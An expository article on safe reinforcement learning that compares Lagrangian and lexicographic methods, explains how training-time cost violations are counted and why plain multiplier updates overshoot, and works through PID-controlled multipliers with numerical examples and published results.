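# Constraint Violations During Training: Lagrangian Methods and Lexicographic Filtering Compared

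## What counts as a constraint violation during training?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, it must also keep some kind of harm, such as collisions or damage to equipment, within bounds. Lagrangian methods subtract an adjustable penalty for harm from the reward, while lexicographic methods rank safety above reward. Both can end in safe behaviour and still cause a lot of harm during training, and the measured amount depends partly on what one counts.

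### A robot crossing a room

A robot might have to cross a cluttered room and reach the far door with few collisions. The program that controls it is the agent. At each time step, the agent receives the robot's state (its position, speed, and distance to nearby objects) and picks an action, such as turning left or driving forward. Its policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. Most policies are probabilistic, meaning that π gives each action a probability in every state. An episode is one attempt to cross the room, which ends when the robot reaches the door or the time limit.

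After each action, the agent receives a reward and a cost. The reward measures progress on the task, here movement towards the door. The cost records unsafe events, and is 1 if the robot has just hit something and 0 if not. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) defines costs this way for Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from 2019 that still shapes most experiments in the field.

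A value function estimates the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows its policy. A Q-function estimates the same total when the agent takes a particular action first. An agent can also learn safety values, which are similar estimates for safety, with higher values meaning safer. Next to a table, for example, "forward" has a lower safety value than "turn left". Researchers often multiply a reward or cost that comes t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant events weigh less.

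At the start the agent knows none of these values, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions end in the table. This does no harm in a simulator. But Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be too crude for some problems, especially those involving people, and expected training to move into the real world in those cases. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, described the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

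### Two ways to state the requirement

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward each time the agent collides with something. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. A small penalty leaves the agent reckless, and a very large one may stop it from learning anything. They also object that a fixed penalty takes no account of whether the agent behaves safely while it is still learning.

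The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, the reward, the cost and a cost limit d. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and J_C(π) for the expected total cost:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ],  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ]

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at time step t, and E is the average over the chance events in the episode. The task is then to

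maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Experimenters mostly set γ to 1 when they measure cost, so J_C is the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. Suppose the robot's limit is 10 collisions per crossing. A policy that averages 9.9 is as acceptable as one that averages none, and if a few more collisions allow a faster crossing, the best policy will use most of its allowance. Ray and colleagues consider this an advantage of the framework. They argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further does not make the system safer in any useful sense.

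The lexicographic problem takes its name from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it for any number of ranked objectives. With safety first and reward second it has two steps. Find the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, and keep only the policies that come within a small margin ε of it:

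Π₁ = { π : J_C(π) ≤ min J_C + ε }

Then maximise J(π) among the policies in Π₁.

The two problems can give quite different answers for the same room. If the safest possible crossing averages 2 collisions and ε is zero, the lexicographic problem admits only policies that average 2, however slow they are, whereas the CMDP allows an average of up to 10. If the room is so crowded that no policy averages fewer than 12, the CMDP has no solution, but the lexicographic problem still does. Skalse and colleagues recommend their formulation for cases like this, where a designer wants as much safety as possible but does not know how much is attainable.

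In a looser lexicographic problem, any safety level above a fixed threshold is good enough, and reward counts only once that threshold is met. If the designer sets the threshold at an expected cost of d, and at least one policy reaches it, this problem and the CMDP have the same solutions, and only the methods differ. A Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and raises λ while cost exceeds the limit and lowers it while it does not. Lexicographic filtering removes the actions in each state whose safety values are too low and takes the most rewarding of those that remain.

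### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Both problems describe the policy that a designer wants to have at the end. Training, however, produces a whole sequence of policies, π_0, π_1, π_2 and so on, and the robot drives around the room under every one of them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore wrote down a stricter problem. At training step k, the agent should

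maximise J(π_k) subject to J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every m = 0, 1, …, k.

The condition also applies to m = 0, the initial policy. If that policy drives at random and already averages 35 collisions, no learning algorithm can satisfy the condition. Satisfying it requires a safe starting policy or some prior knowledge of the room. Stooke and colleagues therefore treat the stricter problem as an ideal to approach.

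In their basic form, neither Lagrangian nor lexicographic methods guarantee that a policy stays within its constraints during training. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note that an iterative search for a CMDP policy should keep every intermediate policy within the constraints, and that the Lagrangian approach relaxes this requirement during training. Skalse and colleagues say that their lexicographic algorithms learn a safe policy in the limit but do not guarantee safety while learning.

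Other researchers use the strict condition as their definition. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safety during learning means that every policy selected for execution has an expected cost of at most d. This limits only the average cost, so a single run can still exceed d, and the experiments have to estimate that average from a finite number of runs.

### Ways of counting

The most common measure is the final cost, the expected cost per episode of the last policy. In the recent benchmark *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) run the finished policy for 128 evaluation episodes and call it safe if its average cost is below 25. They put violations during training in an appendix. Spoor and colleagues average the cost over the last 5% of training. Both measures help predict a trained robot's violations in use, but they show almost nothing about the violations that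 occurred while it was learning.

Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of time steps. It includes everything the agent actually did, and it can be compared between training runs of different lengths. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode over all of training, which can be compared directly with d.

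Stooke and colleagues use a sum that they call the cost figure of merit, here the training violation total:

training violation total = Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d), with J_C undiscounted

If the limit is 10 collisions, a policy that averages 13 adds 3 to the total violation, and one that averages 4 adds 0 rather than subtracting 6.

Some researchers measure how often the cost exceeds the limit but not by how much. The violation frequency in *CSPO* (2026) is the share of training epochs (rounds of gathering experience and updating the policy) whose average cost exceeds the limit. It excludes the first 30% of training. This is a large omission because policies are usually far from safe at the beginning and sharp spikes in cost tend to come early, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*.

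The strictest measure counts individual unsafe events. Several of the studies that Ray and colleagues review totalled the times an agent entered an undesired state during training. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) applies a related rule to test episodes after training, counting an episode as a violation if it incurs any safety penalty. Under that rule, a robot that averages 5 collisions per crossing would fail on nearly every crossing, regardless of d.

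Three invented training runs show how much these measures can differ. Each run goes through six policies that make the same number of crossings, and the limit is 10 collisions per crossing.

| Run | Expected cost of the six policies | Final cost | Average cost | Training violation total | Policies over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 of 6 |
| B | 35, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 1 of 6 |
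| C | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 of 6 |

The three runs have the same final cost. A and B also have the same average cost, which differs from C's. B's training violation total is five times A's, but the share of policies over the limit is five times higher in A than in B. Which of these measures is right depends on the harm in question. B is worse if one spell of 35 collisions per crossing wrecks the robot, and A is worse if every breach of the limit, however slight, requires a report to a regulator.

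Published results diverge in the same way, though less starkly. In their 2019 experiments, Ray and colleagues trained Lagrangian versions of two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and scaled the results so that PPO without any safety constraint scored 1. The TRPO version had the smaller violation at the end of training (0.018 against 0.026) but the higher cost rate over training as a whole (0.265 against 0.245). The ranking changes with the measure, although the gaps are small and rest on three random seeds per task, so they hardly settle which algorithm is safer. More recently, Zhang and colleagues reported that their new rule for updating the multiplier cut the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by 89% and average cost by 67%. The apparent size of the improvement therefore also depends on the measure.

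Ray and colleagues admit that their preference for the cost rate is open to dispute. Their main argument is that a collision below the limit does as much damage as one above it. If each policy in the table made 100 crossings, run C would involve 4,500 collisions without ever breaking the limit, so none of them would appear in its training violation total. They also concede that a very long run can dilute early harm until it no longer shows in the rate, and that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

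The training violation total has two weaknesses. It grows with the number of policies, so it allows a fair comparison only between runs of equal length. It also counts noise as violations. Stooke and colleagues estimate it from the crossings made in training. If a policy's true cost is exactly at a limit of 10 but the estimates alternate between 8 and 12, every second estimate adds 2 to the total, and the estimates below the limit never reduce it. Even so, of these measures, the total most directly shows how far a method exceeds a stated limit while learning. It also works for lexicographic filtering, which may have no d of its own, provided that the experimenter scores both methods against the same limit.

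### How a cautious episode cancels a dangerous one

Runs A and B both average exactly 10 collisions, so both meet the limit on average. In run B, the first policy exceeds the limit by 25, but the five later policies offset this excess by each staying 5 below the limit.

The same offsetting occurs in mathematical work on these algorithms, where the accumulated shortfall against a standard is known as regret. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions. In terms of cost, they are:

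weak regret = Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d)

strong regret = Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

Strong regret for the constraint is the same as the total training violation. Weak regret lets negative terms cancel positive ones, and it is zero for both A and B. It also keeps returning to zero for an algorithm that alternates between a policy 10 over the limit and a policy 10 under it, although that algorithm is unsafe in every second episode. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall. Driving with excessive care in the next episode does not undo the crash. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues had already declined to call such behaviour safe in practice.

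Low weak regret means that a policy drawn at random from the whole sequence meets the limit on average. In run B, such a draw has a one-in-six chance of picking the policy with 35 collisions.

Strong regret prevents cancellation between policies, but a single policy's low-cost episodes can still offset its high-cost ones, because J_C is itself an average over episodes. A robot can meet a limit of 10 by hitting ten things on every crossing, or by making nine clean crossings and hitting a hundred things on the tenth. An ordinary CMDP limit need not count that tenth crossing as a violation. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tests for the second pattern by running a trained policy for 40 episodes per task and tracking the four highest-cost episodes separately against a limit of 25. Designers can constrain such episodes directly, for instance by limiting the probability that an episode's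 cost exceeds some value, or the average cost of the worst few per cent.

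## Why do Lagrangian methods exceed the cost limit while learning?

A Lagrangian method usually starts with no penalty on collisions and raises the penalty only when the measured cost exceeds the limit, so violations have to occur before the penalty becomes large enough to prevent them. The amount of violation depends on the method's step size, the penalty's starting value and the quality of the cost measurements.

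### From a limit to a price

The method combines reward and cost in one function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent chooses, for each policy, the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals J(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the most rewarding one within the limit, which solves the CMDP.

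Lagrangian methods reverse the order by fixing λ, looking for the policy that maximises L, and then adjusting λ. This is easier because, with λ fixed, the task is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc. In general, reversing the order can change the answer, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that here the best attainable value stays the same if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result holds approximately for neural networks that can closely imitate any policy.

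In practice, both quantities change in small steps. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let ∇ be the gradient, the direction in θ that increases a quantity fastest. The two updates are:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η [∇J(π_k) − λ ∇J_C(π_k)]

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + α (J_C(π_k) − d))

Here η and α are the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier λ. If the robot averages 13 collisions against a limit of 10 and α is 0.1, λ rises by 0.3. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward collisions. A method that alternates these updates is called a primal-dual method.

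### Why convergence proofs want a slow multiplier

Every change in the multiplier λ changes the reward that the policy is learning to maximise. If λ changes quickly, the policy never becomes optimal for any one value, and each update to λ is based on the cost of a half-trained policy. Proofs avoid this problem by assuming that λ changes slowly.

Paternain and colleagues' algorithm is a simple example of a Lagrangian method that violates its constraint early in training. It starts with λ = 0, trains a policy almost to completion, takes one step in λ, and trains again. In the first round violations carry no penalty, so the agent learns roughly the policy it would learn with no safety requirement. In their demonstration, an agent in a grid world has to reach a goal by one of two bridges, and the constraint requires it to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The shortest route crosses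 the unsafe bridge, and it remains the best route until λ is large enough to justify the detour, though the agent does end up using the safe bridge.

Training the policy to completion before every multiplier step takes a lot of computation. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) instead updates the policy and the multiplier together, along with a critic, a network that estimates how much of the penalised reward r − λc is still to come. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The critic and the policy use a discounted penalty, which the critic can learn step by step, while the multiplier responds to the original constraint, measured over whole episodes. This lets RCPO handle constraints that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on average motor torque.

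The convergence proof requires both step sizes to shrink over time, with the ratio α/η going to zero. This lets the proof treat λ as constant while the policy converges, and the policy as converged while λ changes. The proof also assumes that any policy at a local minimum of the discounted penalty meets the constraint. Under these conditions, RCPO almost surely converges to a policy within the limit.

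None of this restricts the policies produced during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that if the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

The experiments with RCPO show why designers accept this. Tessler and colleagues limited the average torque of six simulated robots to 25%. RCPO started λ at zero and updated it with a step size of 0.0000005. A fixed λ of 0.00001 left all six robots above the limit. A fixed λ of 0.1 brought four of them below it, but the running robot HalfCheetah earned a reward of −0.4. With RCPO it earned 1,547, at a torque of 26.7%. RCPO's final policies slightly exceeded the torque limit on three of the six robots.

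### A worked example

A one-variable example shows how the violations arise. Suppose the policy is a single number x, which is also its cost, the reward is −(x − 4)²/2, and the cost limit is 1. Without the limit, the best policy would have a cost of 4. The gradient of the reward is 4 − x, which equals 3 at the limit. The multiplier must therefore reach λ* = 3 to make a cost of exactly 1 optimal.

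Both step sizes are 0.5, and both x and λ start at zero. Each round updates the multiplier first and then the policy:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.5 (x − 1)),  x ← x + 0.5 (4 − x − λ)

| Policy | λ used to reach it | Cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 2.69 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 2.23 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3.19 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
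| 7 | 3.31 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.30 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.22 | 0.81 | 0 |

The initial policy is perfectly safe, so the first multiplier update leaves λ at zero and the policy moves towards higher reward with no penalty for cost. The cost reaches twice the limit before λ rises. It then climbs to 2.75, because a multiplier of 0.5 or 1.38 is too small to stop the increase. After six violating policies the cost falls below the limit, stays there for several updates, and then settles at 1 in smaller and smaller swings. The total violation during training is about 6.7, almost all of it from those six policies.

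### Why the cost swings back and forth

The swings have a mechanical explanation that predates deep reinforcement learning. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied the same pair of updates in continuous time, as a way of making neural networks satisfy constraints. They minimise a function f subject to g(x) = 0. In the present setting f is the negative of the reward and g is the cost minus the limit, and the same motion applies as long as λ stays above zero. With dots for rates of change, and ρ for the multiplier's speed relative to the policy's, the two updates become:

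ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g,  λ̇ = ρ g(x)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives:

ẍ + A ẋ + ρ g(x) ∇g = 0,  A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation describes a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the policy towards the limit more strongly the further away it is. Aẋ is the friction, or damping, and comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost, given by the second derivatives ∇²f and ∇²g. If A is positive definite, meaning it damps motion in every direction, and the system stays bounded, the swings lose energy and the policy settles at the limit.

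In the worked example, A is 1 and the equation is ẍ + ẋ + ρ(x − 1) = 0. Its solutions oscillate when ρ exceeds 1/4, or roughly 1/3 with the discrete steps of the table. The example's equal step sizes give ρ = 1, so the cost oscillates. Reducing the multiplier's step size from 0.5 to 0.05 removes the oscillation and gives the slow multiplier required in the convergence proofs. But the cost then climbs to about 3.6 and falls back so slowly that the training violation total reaches 60, nine times the total with the larger step size.

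The damping can also be absent. When Platt and Barr applied the basic method to a decoding problem with a linear objective, its oscillations did not die down until they added a quadratic penalty. Positive damping is not guaranteed for a neural network policy either, because its reward and cost are not convex functions of its weights.

Control engineers would recognise the multiplier update as integral control, meaning a correction proportional to the accumulated past error. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on ADRC, write it out as a sum. As long as λ stays above zero,

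λ_K = λ_0 + α Σ_{k<K} (J_C(π_k) − d).

Suppose the cost swings around the limit like a sine wave. The accumulated excess grows while the cost is above the limit, so λ peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) after the cost peaks. The penalty is therefore strongest when it is no longer needed, and it drives the cost well below the limit. It is weakest when the cost rises through the limit again. In the table, the cost peaks at policy 2, but λ peaks only once the cost has fallen to 0.97.

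In 2020, Stooke and colleagues found this lag in a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons among obstacles, with a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter-cycle apart. Most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried showed oscillation or overshoot that was slow to settle. Their remedy makes the multiplier respond to the current excess cost and its latest rise, as well as to the accumulated excess.

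### A minimum amount of violation

The update rule also sets a floor under the total. The following bound is this text's own derivation, not a result from the works cited. A single update can raise the multiplier by at most α times the measured violation, and it cannot raise λ at all when the measured cost is within the limit:

λ_{k+1} − λ_k ≤ α max(0, measured J_C(π_k) − d)

Adding these inequalities over the whole of training gives:

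measured violation total ≥ (λ_K − λ_0) / α

If the multiplier λ starts at zero and converges to λ*, the measured violations must sum to at least λ*/α, where α is the step size. In the worked example, this bound is 3/0.5 = 6. The actual total is 6.7 because λ overshot to 3.31, which required violations of 3.31/0.5, or about 6.6, and a small second swing added the rest. At a step size of 0.05, the bound is 60, and the total equals the bound because λ never overshoots.

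The derivation does not depend on the task or on how the policy learns, so a better policy optimiser cannot get below the bound. If the policy in the example converges fully before every multiplier update, as in the algorithm of Paternain and colleagues, its costs are 4, 2.5, 1.75, 1.38 and so on, and the excesses sum to exactly 6. This sum excludes the intermediate policies that the optimiser passes through in each round, many of which would also violate the limit.

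With some step sizes, the minimum total violation grows with the length of training. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses multipliers that start at zero and have a step size of β/√K, where β is a constant and K is the number of episodes. If such a multiplier reaches λ* by the end of training, the measured violations sum to at least λ*√K/β. Training for a hundred times as many episodes therefore raises this minimum tenfold, although the average violation per episode can still fall.

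If the multiplier starts at or above λ*, the right-hand side of the bound is zero or negative, so the bound no longer implies any violation. Violations can still occur, however. In the worked example, starting λ at 3 cuts the training violation total from 6.7 to about 1.4. The total does not reach zero because the initial policy has a cost of 0, well below the limit, and the multiplier falls to 2.4 before the cost first exceeds 1. Stooke and colleagues observe more generally that even a lucky starting value can drift away from λ*, because each update only partly optimises the policy.

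Starting λ high is also risky because the best value isn't known in advance. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 different fixed multipliers on each of eight tasks and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. Tessler and colleagues warn that a large penalty early in training can make an agent learn only to satisfy the constraint and settle quickly on a poor policy. They nevertheless started λ at 0.6 for a simulated Mars rover, to shorten the initial phase of learning.

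A larger step size reduces the minimum total violation but doesn't eliminate it. With α = 2, the total in the worked example is 2.4. However, the example uses exact cost measurements. In a task where a four-legged robot runs to a goal, Stooke and colleagues found that raising α made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the largest values also reduced the reward. In the button task, a step size of 0.1 made the multiplier swing from one extreme to the other. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on policies with several constraints, describes primal-dual training as sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and to the relative step sizes.

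The method needs no violations if the most rewarding policy already meets the limit, because λ* is then zero. The bound applies to measured violations, which may differ from the real ones. If the cost estimates are consistently too high, λ can reach λ* with less real violation than the formula gives. Estimates that are consistently too low have the opposite effect.

### Noisy and late measurements

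Cost estimates vary by chance even when the policy stays the same, and a multiplier with a large step size passes this variation on to the policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rule that reacts directly to raw cost measurements amplifies the noise and tends to oscillate. A small step size averages the noise out over many updates, but it also delays the response to real changes in cost and raises the minimum amount of violation.

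Cost measurements also reach the multiplier late. RCPO updates the multiplier only when an episode ends, although it may update the policy several times within the episode. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) holds the multipliers fixed for a whole epoch and then updates them according to the accumulated costs, so unsafe behaviour cannot raise the penalty until the epoch ends. In the worked example, if each cost reaches the multiplier one update late, the peak cost rises from 2.75 to 3.25 and the training violation total rises from 6.7 to about 10.4.

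Late in training, noise and residual swings can keep a policy's cost slightly above the limit. Spoor and colleagues measured the average cost under the plain update over the last 5% of training in four navigation tasks, with ten runs per task. With a limit of 25, the average cost was slightly above the limit in three tasks, at 25.35, 25.52 and 26.73. With a limit of 10, it was below the limit in all four. These excesses are small compared with the overshoot that can occur at the start.

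The lag is harder to manage when safety has to hold in every state and not just on average. A single λ is then not enough, so some methods train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this worsens the oscillations. The network generalises, so a penalty that overshoots near a hazard spreads to safe states nearby. And as the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and training on these can erase penalties that are still needed elsewhere. A robot that has learned to avoid the table may start hitting it again after spending time in another part of the room.

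### When no policy can meet the limit

When no policy can meet the cost limit, λ has no finite value to converge to. In the crowded room, where no policy averages fewer than 12 collisions, a limit of 10 is exceeded by at least 2 at every update. The multiplier grows by at least 2α each time, and the training violation total grows by at least 2 with every policy. Platt and Barr noted the same behaviour for contradictory constraints, such as x = 0 and x = 1, where the system compromises between them while the multipliers grow without bound. They suggested capping the multipliers at some large value.

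RCPO caps the multiplier at λ_max. Tessler and colleagues say that when the method's assumptions fail, the constraint acts only as a penalty with a weight of at most λ_max. The designer must then choose a fixed penalty by hand, which the multiplier was meant to avoid.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a practical case from the control of a building's heating and cooling. The constraint allowed no time outside a comfortable temperature range, but some episodes began outside it, so every policy had a positive expected violation. In all ten runs of the Lagrangian learners, the multiplier finished at its cap of 100, fifty times the largest fixed penalty in the comparison. The Lagrangian learners violated the comfort range less than agents trained with that fixed penalty, but used more energy. A limit above zero would have let the multiplier settle,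 but it would have limited total discomfort instead of requiring comfort at every step.

A very large multiplier can also disrupt learning, because the policy update contains the term λ∇J_C, which grows with λ. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole update by 1 + λ. This keeps the steps to a reasonable size, but the reward's share of the update shrinks towards zero as λ grows. In the crowded room, the agent would end up minimising collisions almost regardless of how long the crossing takes.

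## How much do PID-controlled multipliers reduce violations?

A plain multiplier depends only on the accumulated violation, so it rises too late and then stays high for too long. A PID-controlled multiplier also depends on the current violation and on the latest rise in cost. In the original experiments, this removed most of the swings in cost and lowered the total violation during training over a wide range of settings. But the designer has to choose three constants, and a poor choice can make the agent less safe than the plain update would.

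### The update, line by line

Engineers use PID controllers to hold a quantity such as temperature at a set level. Stooke and colleagues applied the same idea to cost. After each batch of experience, their algorithm takes the average cost per episode, J_C, and computes:

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess over the cost limit, ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement J_prev, and I is the accumulated excess. Both I and J_prev start at zero. The designer sets the gains K_P, K_I and K_D, which weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms. If K_P and K_D are zero, the algorithm is the plain update with step size K_I.

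Suppose the robot's limit is 10 collisions, its average has just risen from 11 to 13, and the integral I was previously 5. Then Δ is 3, I becomes 8 and ∂ is 2. With respective gains of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the multiplier is 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.7. If the next batch averages 9 collisions, Δ is −1, I falls to 7 and ∂ is 0, so the multiplier drops to 0.2. With the integral term alone, it would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.7.

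The proportional term makes the penalty largest when the violation is largest, which corrects the quarter-cycle lag of the plain update. In the mass-on-a-spring description of the training dynamics, it adds friction:

ẍ + (A + K_P ∇g ∇gᵀ) ẋ + K_I g ∇g = 0

As before, x is the policy, g is the cost minus the limit and A is the original damping. The added matrix ∇g∇gᵀ is positive semidefinite, so it never reduces the damping, and it damps only movements that change the cost. A quadratic penalty on violations has a similar effect, but it also adds a term that depends on the curvature of the cost and can reduce the damping.

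The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. It ignores falling cost because a negative term would lower the penalty while the agent was still unsafe. If the robot's average fell from 35 collisions to 25, a derivative term that also responded to decreases, with a gain of 0.2, would subtract 2 from λ even though the robot was still 15 over its limit. In the spring description, derivative control acts like extra mass. The cost starts to rise more slowly, but the existing friction has less effect, and Stooke and colleagues warn that the term may cause instability.

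The proportional and derivative terms cannot replace the integral term. Once the cost settles at the limit, the current excess and the latest rise are both zero, so only the integral term can supply the penalty that keeps the cost there. Without the integral term, the penalty persists only if the agent keeps violating the limit.

To make the faster multiplier usable, Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the penalised reward r − λc would be out of date every time λ jumped. They also smooth the proportional and derivative terms, since a single batch gives only a noisy estimate of cost.

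### The worked example again

In the earlier one-variable example, the cost limit is 1 and the multiplier has to reach 3. The table compares the plain update with two versions that add other terms, all with an integral gain of 0.5.

| Policy | Cost, integral only | Cost with K_P = 1 | Cost with K_P = 1 and K_D = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.94 | 2 |
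| 4 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Training violation total | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The proportional term lowers the peak from 2.75 to 2.25 and removes the swing below the limit. From policy 2 onwards, the excess shrinks by a quarter at each update. The small derivative term removes the remaining rise above 2. A larger derivative term, with K_D = 1, makes the cost oscillate, moving from 2 to 1.25, 2.19, 1.42 and 1.79 before it settles.

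Yet total violations fall only from 6.7 to 6.0, the lower bound for a plain multiplier with this step size. PID control has the same lower bound, whatever its proportional and derivative gains, because at convergence the penalty comes entirely from the integral term.

PID control increases the number of violating policies here. Six policies exceed the limit by more than 0.1 with the plain update, and ten do with K_P = 1, because the cost then approaches the limit slowly from above. The plain update might therefore be preferable if the number of violations matters most, though PID control would be preferable for limiting the worst one.

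Proportional control can still reduce the total violation indirectly, because the extra damping permits a larger integral gain. With K_I = 2 and K_P = 1, the costs are 0, 2, 1.5 and then exactly 1, for a total violation of 1.5. The plain update with the same integral gain oscillates around the limit and accumulates a total violation of 2.4. Adding the proportional term without changing K_I therefore misses much of the possible reduction, at least when the oscillations would have died out quickly anyway.

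The example also confirms that the integral term is necessary. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0, the cost settles at 2.5, where the multiplier is 1.5 only because the cost exceeds the limit by 1.5. Raising K_P brings the cost closer to the limit but never down to it, and this example becomes unstable when K_P exceeds 3.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. A point-shaped robot had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25, and a car had to press buttons with a limit of 50. A four-legged robot with 12 joints did both, with limits of 50 for reaching goals and 200 for pressing buttons. For each task, they compared proportional gains of 0 (the plain Lagrangian method), 0.25 and 1 at integral gains from roughly 0.0001 to 0.1, averaging four runs per setting.

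Proportional control lowered the training violation total in all four tasks for integral gains below 0.1. At higher gains, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. The improvement was clearest where the plain method kept oscillating. In the four-legged button task, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Each swing above the limit adds to the violation total, so removing oscillations that last throughout training can reduce the total by far more than the 0.7 in the worked example.

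The experiments also compared final reward with total violations during training. A large integral gain used alone lowers reward because the multiplier swings between extremes, and the agent learns almost nothing about the task during many updates. In the button task, an integral gain of 0.001 with proportional control kept the multiplier fairly steady, so the agent could learn from the reward at every update. In the four-legged goal task, this combination reached high rewards at violation totals that no setting of the plain method achieved.

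Derivative control removed the overshoot in the four-legged button task, whether Stooke and colleagues added it to the integral term alone or to the proportional and integral terms together. In two further tests, they raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. The derivative term reduced the overshoot and made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit, which gives a human supervisor more time to intervene.

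These results are good evidence that damping works, but the amount by which PID control reduced violations varied with the task and the integral gain, so no single percentage describes it. Stooke and colleagues also tuned the gains by hand. Four runs per setting is few for reinforcement learning, although the same pattern appeared in all four tasks.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the multiplier needed to balance them is also ten times larger, and the old gains act as if they were ten times smaller. Gains that work in one task may therefore be far too weak in another. Stooke and colleagues reduced this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training then looked nearly the same when they scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

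### A less favourable comparison

More recent tests found no consistent advantage for PID control. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the plain update, which they call gradient ascent, with a PID-controlled multiplier on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The cost limit was 25. They measured the share of time steps with cost violations after the cost first fell to the limit, averaged over six seeds.

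| Task | Plain update | PID-controlled multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

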